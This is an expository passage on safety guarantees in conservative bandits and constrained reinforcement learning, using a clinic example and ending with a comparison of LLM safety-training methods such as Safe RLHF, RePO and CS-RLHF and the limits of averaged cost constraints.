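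*Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) avoids this by calculating a single bound on the difference between the alternative's reward and the required share of the default's. In simulations with 20 earlier observations and 200 rounds, the learner had to use the default in 88.2% of rounds with separate bounds. The single bound reduced this to 19.4%. When the learner also re-evaluated its earlier decisions with new data, as Conservative UCB does, it had to use the default in only 0.5% of rounds and earned almost as much as an algorithm without a limit.

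The improvement depended on the earlier data. When all 20 observations came from the default, the algorithm still chose the default in 91.8% of rounds with the joint bound alone, and in 12.1% with re-evaluation added. No method subject to the limit broke it in any simulation. The proof, which covers all rounds together, assumes linear rewards that don't change over time and a known bound on the noise. The simulations satisfied these assumptions, so they don't show how the method performs when they fail.

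Algorithms can also save time by learning during the cautious rounds. For a per-round limit, *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) adds a random change to the default action, small enough that the result is still safe. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, study algorithms that show a user two items and observe only which one the user prefers. Showing the default twice would give no information, so their algorithm pairs it with the item that would give the most. The loss caused by the limit then doesn't grow with the number of rounds. This works because their limit counts only the better item of each pair, so the other may be poor. Such a limit would be hard to defend in a clinic, where the second item would be another patient's treatment.

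### Checks at set dates

Many organizations check results only at certain times, such as the end of a quarter. Garcelon and colleagues adapted their algorithm to a limit on the running total that applies only every $M$ rounds. The learner may then take a risk now if returning to the default until the next check would bring the total back within the limit.

If the limit is checked only every 100 patients, our clinic could give the new treatment to the first ten patients in a row, because 90 patients on the default would make up for it even if none of the ten were cured. If the limit applies after every patient, the clinic could still use the new treatment ten times among the first 100 patients, but only once in every ten. The clinic therefore gets the results of those ten trials sooner when the limit is checked every 100 patients.

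Checking less often saves more cures. If the clinic checked every 2,100 patients, and the new treatment cured a steady 70%, it could use the new treatment from the first patient and never need the default, even with the wide margins. It would then avoid the 112 lost cures. Garcelon and colleagues prove more generally that if the checks are far enough apart, the limit adds nothing to the regret bound. This is consistent with the lower bound of Wu and colleagues, because in a long run the ordinary regret of about $\sqrt{KT}$ is larger than the penalty of $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$.

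The early patients bear the risk, because if the new treatment cured nobody, about 92 patients in a row would receive it before its upper bound fell below the default's 60%. A company can accept a similar run of poor revenue if it has enough cash to last until the next report. When harm is irreversible, checking rarely only delays discovering it.

The dates of the checks must also be predictable. A learner that knows only the shortest possible time between checks can plan for that. Garcelon and colleagues note that if an inspector may come at any time, the learner has to respect the limit in every round, for the same reason that a guarantee at every stopping time has to be time-uniform.

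### Practising in a simulator

A robot that uses reinforcement learning may have to be safe in a building it has never seen. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) first train the learner on many simulated tasks, where violations do no damage. It learns a nearly optimal policy for each type of task and one cautious policy that is safe on all of them. The cautious policy is then the default in the real task.

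At the start of each real attempt, the learner randomly picks either the cautious policy or the most promising of the others. The probability of picking the promising policy starts at zero and rises as results come in. If the average reward or cost differs too much from what the simulator predicted, the learner discards that policy and tries the next. With high probability, every mixture it uses is within the limit on expected cost. The number of real attempts required grows with the inverse square of the cautious policy's safety margin, and a lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

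In a small grid world with ten test tasks, all the methods stayed within the limit, and the new method had about half the regret of the best competitor. This setting was favourable because the tasks differed only in how often the agent slipped, and a policy that was safe on the most slippery task was safe on all of them.

The guarantee needs three assumptions that real applications may not meet. The real task must come from the same distribution as the simulated ones, the simulator must be accurate, and one policy must be safe with a margin on every possible task. Practicing in simulation can also take a lot of computation. With $\delta$ = 0.1%, the algorithm starts by sampling about 48 million tasks. The guaranteed probability of success is still below 99.9%, because the proof adds up many sources of error. It is 93% if it takes 100 representative tasks to cover the distribution.

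### Are these guarantees too cautious to be useful?

Pacchiano and colleagues write that limits that must hold with high probability often lead to overly conservative strategies. Under Conservative UCB, the clinic has to treat about 1,680 patients before it can permanently adopt a clearly better treatment. A hospital that sees 200 such patients a year would wait more than eight years, and its patients would miss cures in the meantime.

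Much of this caution is avoidable. With the narrower margins, the same clinic could switch after about 335 patients. Garcelon and colleagues halved the regret without weakening the limit, and Cheng's learner almost stopped using the default once it had better bounds and varied earlier data. If one algorithm requires a long wait, it is therefore worth looking for tighter bounds before giving up the guarantee.

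The objection is right when the default is barely safe or the run is short. If the default harms 4.9% of patients and the limit is 5%, the lower bounds apply to every algorithm. The clinic then has to find a safer default, collect data elsewhere (for example, in a trial whose participants have agreed to a higher risk), accept a higher limit, or decide that the new treatment isn't worth the risk of testing it.

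The same objection is weak for a website with millions of visitors, because the loss caused by the limit stays nearly fixed while the benefit of a better page grows with every visitor. The difficulty is greatest for rare diseases, where there are few patients to learn from and each mistake may be irreversible.

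## What is still averaged inside a per-round guarantee

The strictest guarantee so far is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the learner uses is within the limit. But this limit usually applies to the policy's expected cost, which is an average over runs. With the algorithm in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, every policy a robot uses while learning meets such a limit with probability at least $1-2\delta$, but a single run can still exceed it.

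The algorithm draws many models of how the robot might move and uses only policies whose expected cost meets a slightly stricter limit in every model. One $\delta$ covers the chance that none of the models is close to the truth, and the other covers errors in the confidence bounds learned from data. Neither covers a single run whose cost is high by chance. In a test with a real remote-controlled race car, the cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions with a pile of tyres. A "safe" policy may therefore hit the tyres sometimes, as long as the average loss is small enough. By Markov's inequality, up to a tenth of its runs could have a cost ten times the limit.

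An expected cost can average over the outcomes of an action, the policy's random choices, and the people or situations it is applied to. Each average can hide harm, and removing each one takes a different method and a different amount of data.

### A safe policy still harms people

The clinic's default treatment harms 2% of patients, well within the 5% limit. Among 100 patients, the probability that it harms at least one is

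$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%.$$

The clinic might prefer to promise that, with 95% probability, it will never harm anybody. Let $p_t$ be the risk that patient $t$ comes to harm, given that nobody was harmed before. Then

$$P(\text{nobody is ever harmed}) = \prod_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-p_t).$$

If every patient faces the same risk, this product is zero, however small the risk is. It is positive only if no single $p_t$ equals 1 and the sum $p_1 + p_2 + \dots$ is finite, so the risk has to shrink toward zero. For example, if the clinic used the schedule that Zheng and Ratliff use to divide $\delta$ over time, the probability of any injury could be 3% in the first year, a quarter of that in the second, a ninth of it in the third and a hundredth of it, or 0.03%, in the tenth. With 100 patients a year, each patient's risk would have to be about 1 in 330,000 by then. Medical treatments don't improve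 at this rate, so the clinic can't honestly make the promise.

The clinic can promise safety to a limited number of patients, but this requires a very low harm rate and much more data. To have a 95% chance of treating 100 patients without injury, it needs a harm rate of at most 0.05%, about a fortieth of the default's. To show with 95% confidence that a treatment is this safe, it would have to observe 5,841 patients with no injuries, compared with 59 for the 5% limit. It needs about 58 unharmed patients for every patient the promise covers.

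### Limits on whole runs

Engineers can sometimes make the risk of each run very small, and for some machines an average is clearly the wrong target. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a limit on expected cost can accept violations in every run if the total amount is small enough. A self-driving car that spends one step in 100 off the road, on every trip, meets a 1% limit on the average share of unsafe steps. They instead require the whole run to stay in a safe set with high probability:

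$$P\big(S_t \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}} \text{ for all } t = 0, \dots, T\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $S_t$ is the state at step $t$. Here $\delta$ is the largest allowed share of bad runs under one fixed policy, not the probability of learning a bad policy.

Wachi and colleagues point out that a strict enough limit on the average share of unsafe steps also keeps the probability of any unsafe step in a run to at most $\delta$. For 100 steps and $\delta$ = 5%, the average share must be at most 0.05%. This limit rules out some policies that meet the limit on whole runs, such as one that rarely enters the unsafe area but stays there for a long time when it does.

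Chen and colleagues bound how much reward the agent loses because of this extra strictness. For long runs, the loss is at most about $\lambda\delta$, where $\lambda$ is the rate at which the best reward would rise if the limit on the average were relaxed. The loss is small if the agent can easily stay safe. Researchers still usually limit averages, because reinforcement learning requires calculating how a small change in the policy affects the constraint, and there was no ready formula for this when the constraint is the probability of a safe run. Chen and colleagues provide one. However, their training method is primal-dual, and their safety result for it again holds on average.

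Checking a finished policy is simpler. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, run a policy $N$ times and count the runs that violate a safety rule. If none do, then with confidence $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$ the policy violates the rule in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs. The calculation is the same binomial one as for the clinic, with whole runs in place of patients, so 59 clean runs are again enough for a 5% limit at 95% confidence. A 0.1% limit at the same confidence takes 2,995 clean runs.

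A guarantee is harder to give once the policy changes, because the existing runs came from the old policy. Suppose the new policy makes no action more than $\alpha$ times as likely as the old one did. The probability of a run is a product with one factor for each step, so over $T$ steps it can grow by a factor of at most $\alpha^T$, and so can the share of bad runs. With $\alpha$ = 1.05 and 100 steps, that factor is about 130. To guarantee that at most 5% of the new policy's runs are bad, the engineers would need about 7,900 clean runs of the old one. Cloete and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is very conservative for long runs and recommend it mainly for short ones.

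### A lottery between two policies

A policy's own random choices can also make its expected cost look better than what it actually does. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, consider agents with several goals, such as speed and low energy use, whose costs must stay within limits during learning. Their algorithm knows one safe policy with cost $c_0$. In each episode it also calculates a more promising policy, and $\bar c$ is the highest cost this policy could plausibly have. If $\bar c$ is above the limit $\tau$, the algorithm draws lots. It picks the known safe policy with probability

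$$\psi = \frac{\bar c-\tau}{\bar c-c_0}$$

and the promising one otherwise, then follows its pick for the whole episode.

Suppose the clinic knows that its default harms 2% of patients and that the new treatment harms at most 8%. With a 5% limit, $\psi$ is 3/6, so the clinic tosses a fair coin each episode to choose between them. If an episode is a month, all patients get the default in about half the months and the new treatment in the others.

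The safety theorem states that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm executes is safe. But the proof shows that $\psi c_0 + (1-\psi)\bar c \le \tau$, which is true of the lottery as a whole. Once the draw has picked the promising policy, the expected cost for that episode can be as high as $\bar c$. The most extreme case is the first episode, when there are no data yet, so the promising policy picks its actions at random and $\bar c$ is the highest cost possible. For the clinic, this would be a harm rate of 100%, and the probability of running the promising policy would be about 3%.

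The possible excess shrinks on average as the algorithm learns. Li and colleagues show that the probabilities $\psi$ sum to at most about $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A promising policy exceeds the limit by at most $\psi(\bar c-c_0)$, so the total excess cost of the policies actually drawn is also at most about $\sqrt{T}$. This is a good result for an algorithm that has to explore, but it isn't the "zero constraint violation" in the paper's title.

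Another version of the algorithm starts without a known safe policy. It tries policies, some of which may be unsafe, until it has enough evidence that their average cost is below the limit. It then uses a random draw from these policies as its safe policy. If it draws an unsafe one, the agent has nothing safer to fall back on in that episode.

The number of injuries would vary less if the clinic tossed the coin for each of 100 patients instead of once a month. The expected number is still 5, but the standard deviation falls from 3.7 to 2.2, and no month has only patients on the new treatment. The final policy that Li and colleagues' algorithm returns also randomizes at each step. But patients who get the new treatment still face an 8% risk of injury. To rule this out, the limit has to apply to every action the policy might pick. The clinic would then have to give up the mixture's extra cures,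 and it could no longer safely try an unrelated treatment on which it has no data.

### One limit for all prompts

A harm rate also averages over the people a policy affects. A treatment that harms 2% of younger patients and 12% of older ones can meet the 5% limit on average, even though older patients face more than twice the permitted risk.

Language models have the same problem with prompts. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, began with a limit on every single answer. Their cost model gives harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score, and they wanted

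$$C(x,y) \le 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every answer } y \text{ the model might give}.$$

They considered this hard to achieve with reinforcement learning because it covers all possible answers, so they replaced it with a limit on the mean, $E[C(x,y)] + m \le 0$, where the margin $m$ is meant to control how often the model gives harmful answers.

The margin only loosely limits how many answers are harmful, because very harmless answers can have very low scores that pull down the mean. If half the answers score −21 and half score 1, the mean is −10, so the language model meets the limit even with a margin of 10, although half of its answers are harmful. HC-RLHF puts a confidence bound on the same kind of mean, so its high-probability guarantee doesn't solve this problem.

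Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the effect "safety compensation". In their example, a language model answers two prompts, with cost scores of −10 and 5. The mean is −2.5, so the model passes, although the second answer is unsafe. They also found the effect in training. Their starting model gave unsafe answers to nearly half the prompts, but its mean cost was already below zero, so further training with a limit on the mean did not make it safer.

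### Counting only the violations

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) replaces each score with its positive part, $\max(C, 0)$, so safe answers count as zero and can't offset unsafe ones. In the two-prompt example, the average becomes (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, which shows the violation. The strong measure of regret also takes positive parts, so safe rounds can't cancel unsafe ones.

In each training step, RePO has the language model answer a batch of prompts and sorts the answers by whether they are safe. It tries to increase helpfulness on all of them and penalizes the cost only on the unsafe ones, with a weight $\lambda$. It raises this weight in proportion to the average violation, up to a cap. Unlike the weight in an ordinary primal-dual method, $\lambda$ never falls, so a period of safe answers doesn't weaken the penalty on later unsafe ones.

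Peng and colleagues trained two small language models with RePO and compared the results with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, another method that limits the mean. The cost model scored answers to one set of test prompts, and GPT-4 judged answers to a mostly different set.

| Model | Method | Mean cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | before training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
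| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The clearest evidence of compensation comes from the first model, where Safe RLHF and RePO reached similar mean costs, but 9.4% of answers were unsafe with Safe RLHF and 3.9% with RePO. With the second model, RePO also had a much lower mean cost, so some of its advantage may come from greater caution in general. According to the reward model, Safe RLHF made both models slightly less helpful than before, while RePO made neither less helpful.

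RePO still doesn't keep every answer within the safety limit. The cost model rated 4% to 9% of answers as unsafe, and GPT-4 rated about 30% as unsafe. Peng and colleagues prove that their penalty is equivalent to the strict limit only if its weight can grow without bound and the optimization is exact, but real training caps the weight and works with batches of prompts. RePO also provides no failure probability $\delta$ for new prompts. A developer could add one by testing the finished model on fresh prompts, as in the Seldonian safety test, with the share of unsafe answers as the harm rate.

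### A penalty on the mean

The position of the average in the formula matters. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also use a penalty that ignores negative values, but they take the average first. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximizes

$$E[\text{reward}] - \lambda \max\big(0,\ E[C] - d\big)$$

with a fixed $\lambda$ and a cost limit $d$. Applied to Peng and colleagues' two scores with a limit of zero, the penalty is zero, because the mean is −2.5. Safe answers can therefore compensate for unsafe ones exactly as in Safe RLHF. Pandit and colleagues state openly that their method enforces safety in expectation and not for each answer. They argue that a limit on each answer would require optimizing against the worst possible answer, which would make training brittle. This is a fair objection to the strict limit but not to RePO, which averages the violations and never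 needs to find the worst one.

The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem about mean cost. If rewards are at most $R$ and $\lambda$ is at least $R/\varepsilon$, the best policy under the penalty has a mean cost of at most $d+\varepsilon$. The proof also needs the best safe policy to have a non-negative expected reward. Otherwise, $\lambda$ may have to be twice as large. The theorem assumes that training finds the exact optimum, and it doesn't involve a data set or a failure probability.

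On 1,172 prompts, people judged CS-RLHF's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 677 cases and more harmful in 455. CS-RLHF also used a new cost model, trained on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe, which was less likely to mistake a harmless answer for a dangerous one because of a word like "lock-picking". Pandit and colleagues leave separating the effects of the cost model and the penalty to future work.

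They do offer a guarantee for individual prompts when the model answers. For each prompt, the language model writes $N$ candidate answers. The system scores each candidate by its reward minus $\lambda\max(0, C-d)$ and returns the one with the highest score. If at least one candidate is safe and $\lambda$ is large enough, the returned answer has a cost of at most $d+\varepsilon$. This removes the average over prompts and requires extra computation, but no extra data. With ten candidates, more than 90% of answers were safe, compared with about 60% for Safe RLHF.

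The condition that at least one candidate is safe fails most often on prompts designed to trick the model, where the guarantee matters most. If each of ten candidates is independently safe with probability 50%, all ten are unsafe only about once in 1,000 times. On a prompt designed to trick the model, that probability might be only 10%, in which case all ten are unsafe 35% of the time. A developer could fix this by always including a standard refusal among the candidates as the default action.

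The cost model's errors would remain. When experts checked 898 CS-RLHF answers that the new cost model had rated safe, they found 56 of them unsafe. Generating more candidates can make this worse, because the system has more chances to pick an answer that the cost model wrongly rated safe. With a heavier penalty of $\lambda$ = 30, all answers in one test scored as safe, including those to prompts meant to trick the model, but many became much less helpful.

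### Protecting smaller groups

The clinic can't measure each patient's risk, because it sees only one outcome per person. It can set a limit for each group it can identify, but every group then needs its own data. Showing with 95% confidence that the harm rate is at most 5% takes 59 patients with no injuries if the limit covers the whole population. Showing it for each of ten groups takes 104 patients per group with no injuries, or 1,040 in total. With 100 groups, the total is 14,900.

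If nobody knows which people are at high risk, a much lower limit on the average still gives some protection. Suppose a developer wants to be sure that at most 5% of prompts have more than a 5% chance of producing an unsafe answer. If more than 5% of prompts were that risky, the overall share of unsafe answers would exceed 5% × 5% = 0.25%. The developer therefore only needs to show that the overall share is at most 0.25%, which takes 1,197 random prompts with one answer each and no unsafe answers. The clinic can't use this method, because even its default harms 2% of patients. With that average, nearly two patients in five could face a risk above 5% while the others face none.

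No test on a random sample can show that every prompt is safe. After 2,995 random prompts without an unsafe answer, a developer can be 95% confident that the share of unsafe answers is at most 0.1%. At that rate, a model that answers a million prompts a day could still give 1,000 unsafe answers daily. The calculation assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts, but people trying to get an unsafe answer don't choose their prompts at random.
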